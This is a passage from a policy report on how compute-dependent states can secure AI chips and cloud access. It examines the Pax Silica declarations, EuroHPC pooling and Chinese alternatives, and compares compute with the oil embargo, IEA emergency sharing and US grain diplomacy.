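The AI Opportunity Statement is a separate and even lighter text, open to governments outside the coalition. Estonia, for example, signed it while becoming only an observer of Pax Silica itself (Estonia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Minister Tsahkna*, 2026). Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes the 35 signatories as "countries and regions" (*Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"*, 2026).

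The signatories of the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, support regulation that promotes innovation and investment, and will explore exporting AI technology together. The statement mentions compute in a list of activities that governments intend to help companies carry out. A state that signs backs the American position on regulation but gains no claim to any chips.

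### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine other members signed another text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The nine were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and Britain. Targeted News Service carried the State Department's announcement. Helberg told the Financial Times that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission would probably sign the following week.

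This declaration is mainly about protecting what members already have. Its definitions are broad, according to 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese news report. "Sensitive technologies" include software, materials, know-how and the means of producing them, and "critical infrastructure" includes ports, energy systems and digital platforms. The State Department also proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, the use of AI in industry, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and technology security.

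Pax Silica's members aim to draw up a joint list of technologies that need more protection, but when they signed, they had not agreed on a list or set up binding joint export controls. Some EU governments worry that Washington's proposed rules are broad enough to limit Europe's freedom to make its own technology policy. The list could matter more to a dependent state than anything else in Pax Silica, because it may restrict what the state can sell to China without adding to what it can buy from the United States.

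### Members that the United States restricted anyway

Singapore was a founding member and signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. The next day, the US Commerce Department released the rule that put Singapore on the list of countries whose chip imports need a licence. The other four countries that the rule added, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil, were not members. This is weak evidence that membership helps a country stay off the list, because dozens of other non-members also stayed off it.

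The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 is a second test. The order covered British, Japanese, South Korean and Australian users, even though their governments had all signed the original declaration. When the government relaxed the order on 26 June, it still gave no foreign organisations access. The ten members that joined in June, including the EU, did so while the order was in force, so they are unlikely to have believed that signing would protect them from another.

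Countries had their own reasons to sign the Pax Silica declaration. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* argues that no country, including the United States, can supply everything AI needs, which gives partners something to offer. Australia, for instance, has energy and minerals, as The Strategist's *Pax Silica can reshape supply chains for greater economic security* notes. The European Commission expects new business for European companies, and its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents international cooperation as a contribution to the EU's technological sovereignty.

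Another reason is that American officials have much discretion over licences. A government can't enforce the declaration, but it can use the meetings to reach those officials and might persuade them to narrow a rule before publication. It can also help write the list of protected technologies. This matters particularly to the Netherlands, whose company ASML has the most to lose from tighter controls on sales to China.

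These are sensible reasons to join an initiative that requires little commitment. According to the Euronews report that Tao cites, however, France called it an attempt to "colonize Europe". That is hard to reconcile with a text that imposes no obligations. Bean records fairer complaints that the initiative is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico.

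Some commentators in India expected Pax Silica to be more useful, as a club whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The United States needs chipmaking materials from Japan, memory from South Korea and lithography machines from the Netherlands. If members had agreed to use these chokepoints on one another's behalf, the United States might have faced serious consequences for cutting one of them off. But Pax Silica directs their combined leverage at outsiders, and its texts contain no procedure for handling a member's difficulties with Washington.

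### Money and exclusivity

Pax Silica has produced few projects. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a fund for minerals, manufacturing and semiconductor supply chains. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) could not establish from public records how much of this, if any, the government had spent. Even if all of it went to compute, it would buy about 5,800 H100-equivalents at $43,000 each, the cost implied by Amazon's New Carlisle site. That is roughly 230 per signatory.

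The department also offered up to $50 million for a system to verify cargo, starting in Panama. The system would help customs officers track sensitive shipments, including chips, which may make smuggling harder, but it would not give Panama any compute.

The largest project so far is a planned industrial zone of 4,000 acres in the Philippines. In May the head of the Philippine agency responsible for the land said the United States had asked for the zone to operate under American law and for its personnel to have diplomatic immunity, and that his government had refused. Helberg denied asking for immunity and said the aim was legal certainty for investors. Whoever is right, a host government should settle jurisdiction before it commits the land.

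The US State Department has drafted a letter warning that a country can't belong to Pax Silica and also join "duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations, meaning China's rival organisation. The letter is addressed to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement, according to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post. The draft was undated, and Reuters could not find out when, or in what form, the department would send it.

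If the department sends the letter as drafted, members will have to give up a possible Chinese supplier in exchange for an American initiative. Japan and Australia would lose nothing, since they were never going to rely on Huawei. But Kazakhstan, which has joined both organisations, could no longer use the prospect of one supplier to bargain with the other. A state in that position could reasonably ask for a licence exemption or a fixed number of chips before agreeing.

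### Time on Europe's shared supercomputers

Dependent states can instead pool their money. Europe has done this longest and on the largest scale, through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC). The EU and participating countries set it up in 2018 to buy supercomputers together.

LUMI, in the Finnish town of Kajaani, shows how the sharing works. The EU paid half the cost, and a consortium of Finland and ten other European countries paid the rest. EuroHPC allocates half of the computing time through calls open to applicants from across Europe. The consortium's members divide the other half in proportion to what they paid. A country that paid 2 percent of the total cost therefore controls 2 percent of the computing time, which is equivalent to having about 240 of LUMI's roughly 12,000 AMD accelerators all year.

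Researchers apply for the EU's share, and expert reviewers rank the larger proposals on scientific merit. In 2025 EuroHPC added quicker routes for companies working on AI. Beginners could get up to 5,000 GPU-hours and more experienced companies up to 50,000. Anyone who needed more had to go through a fuller review. One GPU-hour is one accelerator running for an hour, so 50,000 would run 100 accelerators for about three weeks. SK Telecom used at least 1.8 million GPU-hours, 36 times the 50,000 limit, in the main phase of training its A.X K1 model.

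This system is good for research and for adapting existing models. It is poorly suited to a public service, because users get a fixed amount of time and their jobs wait in a queue. A hospital using a model to treat patients, for example, can't wait for a climate simulation to finish. The owners would have to reserve some accelerators permanently to run services in an emergency, which would leave fewer for the scientists who use them now.

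Europe's largest shared machine is JUPITER, which opened at Jülich in Germany in September 2025 and cost about €500 million. Its roughly 24,000 Nvidia accelerators of the H100 generation provide about 2 percent of the capacity Epoch AI projected for SpaceX's Colossus 2.

### The planned gigafactories

The European Commission wants to close some of this gap with "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 of the latest accelerators. In February 2025 it announced a €20 billion fund for four of them, and in April it raised the number to as many as five. By June 2025 it had received 76 expressions of interest, covering 60 sites in 16 member states. Progress has been slower since then, and EU governments adopted the necessary legal changes only in January 2026. Sites of this size take years to finance, connect to the grid and equip, so they are unlikely to help European ministries through the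 present shortage.

Five gigafactories would hold about 500,000 accelerators in total. The UAE, with a population of about 11 million, reportedly negotiated an annual quota of that size.

The EU would also be buying most of those chips from the United States. In a joint trade statement in August 2025, it said it intended to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips, which is a million accelerators at $40,000 each. It also planned to adopt American security requirements to stop the chips from leaking to countries of concern. The United States, using the same weak verb as in Pax Silica, would "endeavor" to facilitate the exports once the requirements were in place.

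Private investors are meant to provide about two-thirds of the money for a gigafactory's computing equipment, with the EU and national governments providing the rest. If computing time is divided in proportion to funding, the public share of a 100,000-chip site would be equivalent to only about 33,000 accelerators. That could still run some 500 copies of a model the size of Kimi K3, a substantial fallback for the countries that share it.

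### Pooling among middle powers

Countries outside Europe could do something similar. The Portulans Institute, for example, proposes that a group of states control a small amount of compute, enough to make their dependence reversible. Under larger schemes, middle powers would combine their budgets to train their own models.

Countries that pool their money can build a larger machine. Suppose ten countries each have $100 million. At $43,000 per H100-equivalent, each could build a site with about 2,300 H100-equivalents, or together they could build one with 23,000. The joint site could train models that none of the ten could attempt alone, and it would need one team of scarce engineers instead of ten. The countries could also place a single large order early, which matters in the present shortage. The joint site would still have less than 3 percent of New Carlisle's capacity, so the countries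 would not catch up with the leading American developers.

Countries that pool their compute still depend on the same chip suppliers. If ten countries share a facility that runs on Nvidia chips, a single refusal by the US government to allow exports could cut off all ten. A group that included the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea would have more leverage, because it could threaten to withhold something the United States needs. But that leverage would come from the members' control over parts of the chip supply chain, and they could use it without building a shared data centre.

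The hardest question is who gets priority in a shortage. A shared reserve saves money only if the members don't all need it at once. If each of the ten members needs 1,000 accelerators to keep its essential services going, a reserve of 3,000 can fully cover up to three members when a missile or a cut cable takes out their data centres. But if the United States cuts off all ten at the same time, as it cut off every foreign user of Fable 5, the reserve split equally gives each member 300, enough to run four copies of Kimi K3 instead of the fifteen that 1,000 would run.

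Whatever the voting rules, the host also has an advantage because its police can reach the building. Even in a union as close as the EU, governments put their own hospitals first when masks were short at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. In March 2020, France requisitioned its mask stocks and Germany banned most exports of protective equipment, even to other EU members. Both relaxed these measures within weeks, but hospitals had needed the equipment immediately.

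A pool can reduce this danger by spreading its machines over several countries, so that each holds some of the others' capacity, and by fixing emergency shares in advance, as oil-importing countries did for oil in the 1970s. EuroHPC's machines are already spread out, and its rules allow special access in a crisis to the EU's share of computing time, but not to national governments' shares. Most of all, members need to write down which services count as essential, because otherwise every government will claim in a crisis that all of its services are essential.

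### Chinese chips and cloud services

China is the only supplier that could replace the United States at every layer, but it has very little hardware to export. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, a senior American export official, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and that most would stay in China. Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2026 output at under 4 percent of Nvidia's in computing power. If Huawei exported a quarter of that output, foreign buyers would share the equivalent of less than 1 percent of Nvidia's production.

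Known sales are smaller still. In May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister announced the plan for 3,000 Huawei chips as part of a national AI system. The government withdrew the announcement the next day, and Huawei said it had not sold any Ascend AI chips in the country. If the chips had arrived and were 910Cs, RAND's comparison suggests they would have done the work of about 1,000 Nvidia B200s. In July 2025, the press reported that Huawei was offering a few thousand older chips to customers in the Gulf and Thailand but had not completed a deal.

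American law also discourages buying Chinese chips. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break US export rules, because Huawei had probably designed or made them with American technology. A ministry that bought them might therefore risk its access to American chips and cloud services, and would get slower hardware with worse software.

Cloud services are a more substantial Chinese export. The Oxford census of nine cloud providers found 132 regions with accelerators. Chinese companies ran 39 of them, and only 22 of the 132 were in China, so at least 17 Chinese-run regions were abroad. The three European companies ran six in total. The census did not count chips, so some of the 17 may be tiny. A new Chinese cloud region also doesn't necessarily provide AI compute. Huawei opened one in Cairo in 2024, but South Africa was the only African country where the census found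 accelerators.

A cloud customer of Alibaba in Malaysia or Huawei in Riyadh is safe from an American order to close its account, at least while the Chinese company is willing to defy one, but US export controls can still limit the compute available to it. Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries have needed a US licence for advanced Nvidia chips since 2023, so they can't easily use those chips to expand or modernise their overseas data centres. Chinese AI developers also compete with the dependent states for the same machines, because they can't get enough compute at home and rent a good deal of it abroad.

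### China's rival organisation

China's AI diplomacy is more advanced than its hardware. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping launched it a year later. Xi used the launch to promote China's open-weight models, the only part of China's offer that any state can get immediately and keep. But the models still need chips to run on, and most states will use American ones.

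Beijing objects to Pax Silica as a closed and exclusive circle, and its foreign ministry describes AI as the common wealth of humanity. But China's own conduct gives dependent states reason for caution. According to the Reuters report, China has used its near-monopoly over critical minerals to retaliate in its tariff war with the United States, and it was considering limits on foreign access to some of its leading AI models. A state that moved from an American cloud to a Chinese one would still depend on a foreign government's decisions.

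The option of buying Chinese chips is useful mainly in bargaining. Washington was willing to supply the Gulf partly because it feared that Huawei would do so instead, and the draft letter to the 35 signatories suggests it still has that fear. But the threat's credibility depends on China's ability to deliver, and American officials can read the production estimates. An order for 100,000 Huawei chips would take half of a year's output, by Kessler's estimate.

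### Schemes for the poorest states

States with no money, minerals or spare electricity to trade have to rely on aid, which has so far brought them little AI compute. Development banks mostly finance the infrastructure that AI compute needs. In 2025 the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's arm for private investment, committed $100 million in loans to Raxio, a company that builds data centres in African countries including Ethiopia, Mozambique and the Democratic Republic of Congo. These are co-location centres, which provide power, cooling and network links but not accelerators.

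The United Nations has so far only requested funding. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion global fund to build AI capacity in developing countries, covering skills and data as well as compute. If the whole fund went to compute at New Carlisle's prices, it would buy about 70,000 H100-equivalents, or about 6 percent of the capacity projected for Colossus 2. The University of Cape Town's shared servers, which have a $4.2 million budget, are closer to the scale of what African researchers can get.

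## Comparison with oil: concessions, embargo and emergency sharing

In December 2025 Jacob Helberg said that the twentieth century ran on oil and steel, while the twenty-first "runs on compute" (quoted by Yew and colleagues). The comparison appeals to dependent states because oil's history includes foreign companies controlling a resource on a state's own land, a sudden refusal to sell, and a treaty that importers wrote to protect themselves. Compute resembles oil most in how long buyers keep needing foreign skills and least in storage. The 1973 embargo also worked in almost the opposite way to a ban on chip exports.

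### Foreign companies on a state's own land

An oil concession gave a company the exclusive right to find and produce oil over a large area for decades. In 1901 the Shah of Persia granted the British investor William Knox D'Arcy such a right over most of the country for 60 years. In return D'Arcy paid £20,000 in cash and another £20,000 in shares, and promised 16 percent of annual net profits. The company that grew out of this deal, later called Anglo-Iranian, is now BP.

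The company decided how much to produce, and the government had to rely on the company's accounts to know what it was owed. Yew and colleagues, drawing on the historian Katayoun Shafiee, describe how the company responded to disputes over money with new royalty formulas. The two sides then argued about arithmetic instead of who should run the industry. British oil companies trained local workers mainly to make them more productive. Few learned enough to run an oil field, and the engineering and research stayed abroad.

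### Profit sharing and nationalisation

In December 1950 Saudi Arabia and Aramco, then owned by American oil companies, agreed to split profits equally, as Venezuela had arranged in the 1940s. Aramco could subtract its new Saudi taxes from its US tax bill, so the US Treasury bore much of the cost. According to Daniel Yergin's history of the oil industry, *The Prize* (1991), Aramco paid Saudi Arabia $39 million in 1949 and $110 million in 1951, while its US taxes fell from $43 million to $6 million.

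The companies still set the "posted price" used to calculate profit. If a barrel posted at $2.00 cost 20 cents to produce, the government got half of $1.80, or 90 cents. Lowering the posted price by 10 cents cost the government 5 cents a barrel, whatever the oil sold for. The companies cut posted prices in 1959 and 1960, and five producing states responded by founding the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC).

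Iran had tried to take full control in 1951 by nationalising Anglo-Iranian. The British technicians left, and the big oil companies refused to buy or ship the oil. According to Yergin, output fell from 666,000 barrels a day in 1950 to 20,000 in 1952, while other countries pumped enough to replace the lost supply. In 1953 a coup with American and British support removed the prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh. The next year a consortium of foreign companies took over running the industry, though Iran kept formal ownership.

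Nationalisation went better in the 1970s, when oil was scarce and producers could find other buyers. Saudi Arabia acquired Aramco in stages and owned all of it by 1980. But Yew and colleagues find that producing countries stayed dependent on foreign expertise, partly because their staff had mostly learned to operate particular suppliers' machines.

### Whether "sovereign AI" is a new concession

The skills problem also applies to compute. Nvidia has trained over 100,000 developers in India as part of its sovereign AI work there. Its tools for building models are open source, but Yew and colleagues point out that using them in a finished service requires a licence that starts at $4,500 per GPU per year. Engineers who know only these tools would also find it harder to move a site to another company's chips.

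They suggest that governments distinguish training in one supplier's products from training that applies to any supplier's. Aramco, now Saudi-owned, scores its suppliers on local salaries, training and research, and a government buying compute could score its suppliers the same way.

Yew and colleagues admit that the comparison has limits. The oil companies came to buy something the host had, whereas AI companies come to sell. Oil is also found only in certain places, while companies present AI as something any country can develop. They answer that a seller can still take something valuable from the host, such as data, electricity or land.

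That is a fair warning for countries that host foreign data centres, but they have less to bargain with than oil states did. Iran found in 1951 that buyers could replace even a major oil producer, and spare electricity and land are much easier to replace than oil.

Host countries also gain less bargaining power over time with compute than they did with oil. The economist Raymond Vernon argued in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) that a foreign investor's bargaining position weakens after it has built a mine or developed an oil field, because it can't take the investment home. He called this the "obsolescing bargain", and it helps explain how oil states won better terms. A data centre is just as hard to move, but its chips age quickly and the host needs the supplier for the next ones, so the supplier regains much of its bargaining power with each new generation. A government that seized a data centre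 would get a building, a grid connection and chips that fall further behind every year, rather than the decades of income it could expect from a nationalised oil field.

### The embargo of 1973–74

On 16 October 1973, ten days after Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, six Gulf producers raised the posted price of oil by 70 percent, from about $3 to $5.11 a barrel. The next day Arab producers agreed to cut output by at least 5 percent a month until Israel withdrew from the territory it had occupied in 1967. Within days they also stopped selling oil to the Netherlands and to the United States, which was sending arms to Israel. They later extended the embargo to Portugal, Rhodesia and South Africa. In November they deepened the production cut to 25 percent. Countries they considered friendly, including Britain and France, were supposed to receive their normal supplies. From January 1974 the Gulf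 price was $11.65, almost four times the pre-war level.

The production cuts reduced the total supply of oil, whereas the embargo mainly changed where it went. Suppose Arab producers supply 50 units of oil and other producers another 50, and the United States normally buys 20 of the Arab units. If the Arab producers refuse to sell to the United States but keep pumping, oil companies can send those 20 units elsewhere and ship 20 non-Arab units to the United States. Some tankers sail further, but all buyers still get their usual amount. If Arab producers also cut their output by a quarter, total supply falls by 12.5 units, and the same reshuffling leaves every buyer with 12.5 percent less oil.

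During the embargo, the big oil companies sent Arab oil to permitted countries and oil from elsewhere to the embargoed ones. By Yergin's account, supplies fell short of earlier forecasts by 18 percent in the United States, 17 percent in Japan and 16 percent in Western Europe.

Britain's place on the friendly list did not protect it. Prime Minister Edward Heath asked the heads of BP and Shell to put British customers first, and both refused, although the British government owned about half of BP. They feared that other governments would retaliate if the companies favoured one country.

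### Whether chips can be rerouted

Oil companies could get round the embargo because refineries can usually replace one country's crude with another's, non-Arab producers had oil to sell, and Arab governments didn't control where the companies sent that oil. Chip buyers have no comparable second source. American export law still applies to restricted chips when they are resold, and Nvidia has to obey it. If Washington refuses a licence to a ministry in Lisbon, Nvidia can't replace the refused chips with ones meant for Madrid.

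Smuggling is an illegal form of rerouting, and it may have supplied about a third of China's compute. A small state would need far fewer chips than China, and smugglers could probably supply a modest reserve, since a thousand accelerators fit into 125 standard eight-chip servers. But the state would be unlikely to get official repairs, and it would risk losing access to American cloud services if it were caught.

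Renting compute abroad is closer to what the oil companies did. A Brazilian company waiting for a chip licence can rent accelerators in Ireland, and only data has to cross a border. The November 2026 rule restricts large-scale renting by companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries, but not by Brazilian companies. To deny another country this option, Washington would also have to order cloud companies to turn away customers from that country.

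The oil shortage of 1973 reached friendly countries because the total supply fell. Refusing a chip licence doesn't reduce the total supply of chips, and in a market as tight as 2026's, another customer soon buys them. Other buyers therefore gain slightly from the refusal and have less reason to help the refused country than oil importers had to help each other in 1974. The harm spreads mostly to countries that smugglers might use as a route. Singapore and Malaysia, for example, now need licences because Washington is worried about smuggling to China.

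### The emergency sharing agreement

In November 1974 sixteen importing countries, including the United States, signed the treaty that set up the International Energy Agency (IEA). The treaty, *Agreement on an International Energy Program* (amended text, 2018), required each member to hold enough oil to last 60 days without net imports, and provided for a later increase to 90. According to the IEA's official history, the 90-day standard dates from January 1980. Net exporters such as Canada and Norway don't have to hold any reserves.

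The treaty also has a system for sharing oil, which applies when the members together lose supplies equal to at least 7 percent of their normal consumption. Suppose they use 40 million barrels a day and lose 4 million, or 10 percent. Each member first cuts its consumption by 7 percent, which together saves 2.8 million barrels a day. The other 1.2 million come from reserves, in proportion to what each member is obliged to hold, so a member with a tenth of the total obligation contributes 120,000 barrels a day. Members with more oil than these rules allow them must supply those with less. If the loss reaches 12 percent, each member cuts consumption by 10 percent.

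Another rule covers a shortage in one country, such as the one the Netherlands faced in 1973. The country itself bears a loss of up to 7 percent of its consumption, and the others make up any loss beyond that. If it normally uses 1 million barrels a day and loses 200,000, it does without 70,000 and receives 130,000.

If the agency's staff find that the loss is large enough, the sharing measures take effect unless a special majority of members votes to stop them. The *Agreement on an International Energy Program* allows about eight days for meetings and another 15 for governments to act. A United States statute reproduced in OpenJurist's *Part B* lifts certain restrictions on oil exports for shipments to other members, but only once the sharing system is active.

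According to the IEA's history, its members had never activated the emergency sharing system by the mid-1990s. Sweden asked them to in 1979, but no formal action was necessary. Governments preferred more flexible measures, mainly selling oil from their reserves at the same time. IEA's *Oil security and emergency response* lists six such collective actions: one each in 1991, 2005 and 2011, two in 2022, and the largest in March 2026.

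### Oil reserves in the 2026 war

On 11 March 2026, with the war against Iran disrupting shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, IEA members agreed to release 400 million barrels from their oil reserves. Schuler (2026) reports in *IEA Moves to Accelerate Oil Reserve Releases as Hormuz Crisis Drags On* that they had released about 330 million by mid-October. That is an average of 1.5 million barrels a day since the announcement. In June the agency expected world supply in 2026 to average 3.9 million barrels a day less than in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IEA says OECD oil stocks fall to lowest since 1990* (2026). On these figures, the reserves replaced roughly two-fifths of the loss.

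According to the agency's head, Birol, in *IEA Executive Director statement on oil markets*, it also helped that Gulf producers found other export routes, countries including the United States and Brazil supplied extra oil, and China cut its crude imports by nearly half.

The reserves were less useful against the diesel shortage. Crude made up 72 percent of the volumes members had pledged by mid-March, according to the IEA (2026), but the wars in Iran and Ukraine had damaged refineries. Diesel reached a record $6.52 a gallon in the United States on 22 September, according to the Associated Press's *After threatening to ban U.S. exports of diesel fuel* (2026). The Trump administration warned that it might ban diesel exports unless Europe released more from its stocks.

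On 2 October the G7 countries agreed to release 100 million barrels and not to restrict energy exports to one another. President Trump then said of the ban, "we were never going to do it". Analysts quoted in The Straits Times' *G-7 countries agree on release of diesel and oil stocks* (2026) called the agreement a political statement, not a binding commitment. *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release* (Abnett and Hansen, 2026) reports that some governments and analysts doubted that all of the oil was additional to the March pledge. World oil stocks rose by 52 million barrels in October as supply exceeded demand for the first time since the war began, but diesel was still scarce in mid-November, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Export zieht wieder an*.

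The reserves gave importers time, as their founders intended, but gave Europe much less protection against the United States, a fellow member on which it had come to rely for diesel. A compute agreement would have this problem from the start. The IEA's founders were mostly importers worried about suppliers outside the group, but the United States would be the main supplier in any compute agreement it joined.

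### What a compute reserve would hold

Ninety days of imports is a sensible size for an oil stockpile because an economy uses oil soon after it arrives. Chips keep working when deliveries stop, so a stockpile of 90 days' chip imports would only let a country keep expanding its computing capacity for another three months. A better measure for a chip stockpile is the number of accelerators that essential services would need if they lost their hosted models and rented compute.

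Chips are also poorly suited to stockpiling, because a stockpile's share of the world's growing computing power would shrink by about 60 percent a year. Oil stored in 1980 would still run an engine. To keep a reserve of 1,000 accelerators no more than four years old, a state would have to replace 250 a year, which would cost $10 million at $40,000 each.

The diesel shortage suggests that a compute reserve would need to hold more than accelerators. Like crude oil without a refinery, accelerators in boxes are of little use without servers, power, cooling, a stored open-weight model and people who have practised running it. A ministry would struggle to assemble all of this within weeks during a crisis.

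Burning a barrel of oil uses it up, but a researcher can run experiments on a chip for years and still give it back in an emergency. The best compute reserve would therefore be a working data centre. Universities could use it in normal times, on condition that they stop within an hour if a hospital needs it.

A government might also draw on private companies' supplies, as oil importers do. Many IEA members make oil companies hold part of the national reserve, and industry stocks accounted for 117 million barrels of the volumes pledged in March. A law could require large commercial data centres to hand over 5 percent of their accelerators within a day, so a site with 20,000 would provide 1,000. But an American operator might be unable to comply if Washington ordered otherwise.

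### Reserved cloud time

A state that doesn't want to own machines could pay a cloud company for the right to use some in an emergency. The state would hold an option rather than a stockpile, because unused computing time can't be saved. At an illustrative $2 per accelerator per hour, reserving 1,000 accelerators all year would cost $17.5 million, even if the state never used them. The price could be much lower if the company could rent them to other customers in the meantime. Cloud companies already sell cheap computing time that they can take back at short notice, and Amazon gives two minutes' warning.

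Reserved time in another country would be good protection against a fire, a power failure or a missile attack at home, but not against an American cut-off if the provider were American. The oil rules suggest a partial solution. According to the IEA, a member can count oil stored abroad towards its 90 days if the host government has agreed to guarantee access. Portugal, for example, could reserve accelerators that a French company runs in France, with a guarantee from the French government. The United States could still refuse France new chips, but it couldn't simply order the French company to close Portugal's account, as it could with an American company.

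Several states could combine such reserves and adopt the oil treaty's automatic trigger. A member that lost a fifth of its essential computing capacity would do without the first 7 percent and run the rest of the displaced work on other members' machines. The transfer could take hours, whereas the IEA expected shared oil to take weeks to arrive. But a single American order could affect every member at once, so each would still need some chips of its own for essential services.

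| Property | Oil | Compute | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where supply arises | Underground, often in states that needed foreign companies to extract it | In a few companies' designs and factories | No |
| Dependence on foreign skills | Lasted long after nationalisation | Likely wherever staff learn only one supplier's tools | Yes |
| Storage | Oil keeps for years with little loss | Computing time can't be stored, and chips in storage fall behind | No |
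| Substitution | Another country's crude will usually do, but engines can't switch fuel quickly | Few other chips will do, though an older or open-weight model can handle some of the work | Partly |
| Durability | A barrel burns once | A chip works for years after supply stops | No |
| Number of suppliers | Dozens of exporting countries, some of which coordinate | One main chip factory company, a handful of designers and one state that licenses most sales | Partly: suppliers can deny both, but far fewer control compute |
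| Rerouting | Oil companies did it legally and within weeks | Smuggling, or renting abroad where the rules allow it | Only for rented compute |

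## Comparison with grain: food aid, embargo and guaranteed purchases

Oil exporters had to coordinate before they could put pressure on a buyer. The United States supplied so much grain in the 1960s and 1970s that it could try alone, which makes grain the closer comparison for compute. In 1974 the US agriculture secretary, Earl Butz, said "food is a weapon". Paarlberg (1985), in *Food Trade and Foreign Policy*, argued that governments seldom use food this way, because most care more about their own farmers and food prices. He examined two exceptions in detail: President Johnson's handling of food aid to India and President Carter's embargo on the Soviet Union.

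### Grain for India, a few weeks at a time

Public Law 480 let India buy surplus American grain with its own currency, and India came to rely on these purchases. According to a participant's account in The Globalist, an Indian official who was asked about grain stocks replied, "Our reserves are in the grain elevators in Kansas."

In 1965 Johnson stopped approving long agreements and began releasing grain for a month or two at a time, a practice that became known as the "short tether". The State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in India to the White House* describes the effect. The last shipment under a sixty-day agreement signed on 26 July was due by the end of October, and even if Johnson renewed the agreement immediately, there would be a gap before more grain arrived. The embassy had sent numerous messages about this and received no reply.

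Johnson had Agriculture Secretary Orville Freeman get a commitment from India to develop its farming quickly, with a guaranteed minimum price for farmers, more fertiliser and new seeds. He also wanted other countries to share the cost. *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson*, written by his national security adviser, shows that under this approach the United States would match new grain that India obtained elsewhere, so a million tonnes from other sources could justify a million more from America.

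Johnson also resented India's criticism of the Vietnam War. In February 1966 he told Freeman that an agreement with India would not be a "one-way deal", according to the Miller Center's *No "One-Way Deal"* (1966). According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, he said that November that he didn't want to write Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's foreign policy, but that the least her government could do was "quit kicking us".

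Johnson was also trying to prevent a famine. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 339* (1965) warned that the main obstacle might be ships, Indian ports and distribution inside India, more than the supply of grain. But his delays made the logistics harder. He released 900,000 tonnes in December 1966 after two congressional teams reported to him, according to *India Before 91* (1966). Grain took six to eight weeks to reach India, where officials expected a crisis in February.

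India changed its farm policy, and its wheat harvest roughly doubled between 1965 and 1971. Johnson can take only part of the credit, because India's agriculture minister, C. Subramaniam, already wanted many of the same reforms. Johnson got very little on Vietnam, as his complaint of November 1966 shows. The pressure also caused resentment. The United States demanded that India abolish its "food zones", which restricted the movement of grain between regions, and the Indian magazine Mainstream Weekly attacked this demand as interference in the country's internal affairs.

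In December 1971, after Washington suspended economic aid over India's war with Pakistan, India cancelled its grain imports from the United States before the existing agreement had expired, according to The Critical Indian's blog post *Bihar Famine and American Diplomacy* (2020). India bought American wheat again within a few years, after poor harvests.

Johnson had asked India to become self-sufficient in food because he feared that its needs would outgrow America's capacity to meet them. India's drive for self-sufficiency was therefore not only a backlash against him. The US government, by contrast, hopes that most buyers of American chips will keep building on American technology, so a dependent state can't expect its compute supplier to insist that it become self-sufficient.

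A short tether, in which supply is approved for brief periods, would work best on hosted models and rented compute, because a state can't stockpile them. For chips, the nearest equivalent is a licence exemption with an end date, like G42's, because Washington can ask for further concessions before each renewal.

### The soybean restriction of 1973

India knew that Washington wanted something from it, but Japan had not quarrelled with anyone when the United States restricted its soybean supply in 1973. A shortage of animal feed had driven up American prices, partly because the Peruvian anchovy fishery, a major source of protein for livestock, had collapsed the year before. In late June the Nixon administration banned exports of soybeans, cottonseed and their products to all countries. Within a week it replaced the ban with licences that let exporters ship only half of the soybeans they had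 already contracted to sell. The controls ended with the new harvest.

Japan, which bought most of its soybeans from the United States, responded by looking for land elsewhere. Its agronomists worked with Brazilian researchers on the Cerrado, a savanna whose soil most people had thought unsuitable for large-scale farming. farmdoc daily (2025), a University of Illinois publication, reports that the joint programme lasted about 20 years and cost the two governments billions of dollars. The programme had little effect on output in the 1970s but contributed to Brazil's later expansion.

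Sources disagree about how much the restriction contributed to Brazil's rise. The Earth Policy Institute's *The Brazilian Dilemma* argues that the restriction led Japan and European countries to encourage soybean growing in Brazil and Argentina. The Agricultural Policy Analysis Center's *Japan's 21-year aid program helped put Brazil on the soybean map* lists it as only one of several causes, along with Brazil's development of varieties suited to regions where day length varies little. Much of the early growth was in the temperate south, where farmers needed neither the new varieties nor Japanese money. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Embargoes, Surplus Disposal, and U.S. Agriculture* (1986) found that the short embargoes of the 1970s had little lasting effect on trade. farmdoc daily (2018) suggests that the damage was cumulative, since the United States stopped some or all sales four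 times in seven years.

The restriction most likely gave Japan a reason to invest in something Brazil was already doing. The investment took decades to create a competitor for American farmers, and the United States is still Japan's largest supplier of soybeans. A government that finances a rival chip industry should expect to wait at least as long, and it would have no equivalent of the Cerrado's unused land to start from.

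### The guarantee in the 1975 agreement

The United States had a different problem with the Soviet Union, which bought grain suddenly and in secret when its harvests failed. In 1972 the Soviet Union took 31 percent of American wheat exports, and American food prices rose. According to *Long-Term Bilateral Grain Agreements With the Soviet Union and China* (1989), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office, the US government asked two companies to suspend corn sales in October 1974, and within 15 days the Soviets agreed to limit their purchases. In July 1975 the Soviets bought nearly 10 million tonnes in a week. The US government halted further sales and then said it would not resume them until the Soviets signed a long-term agreement.

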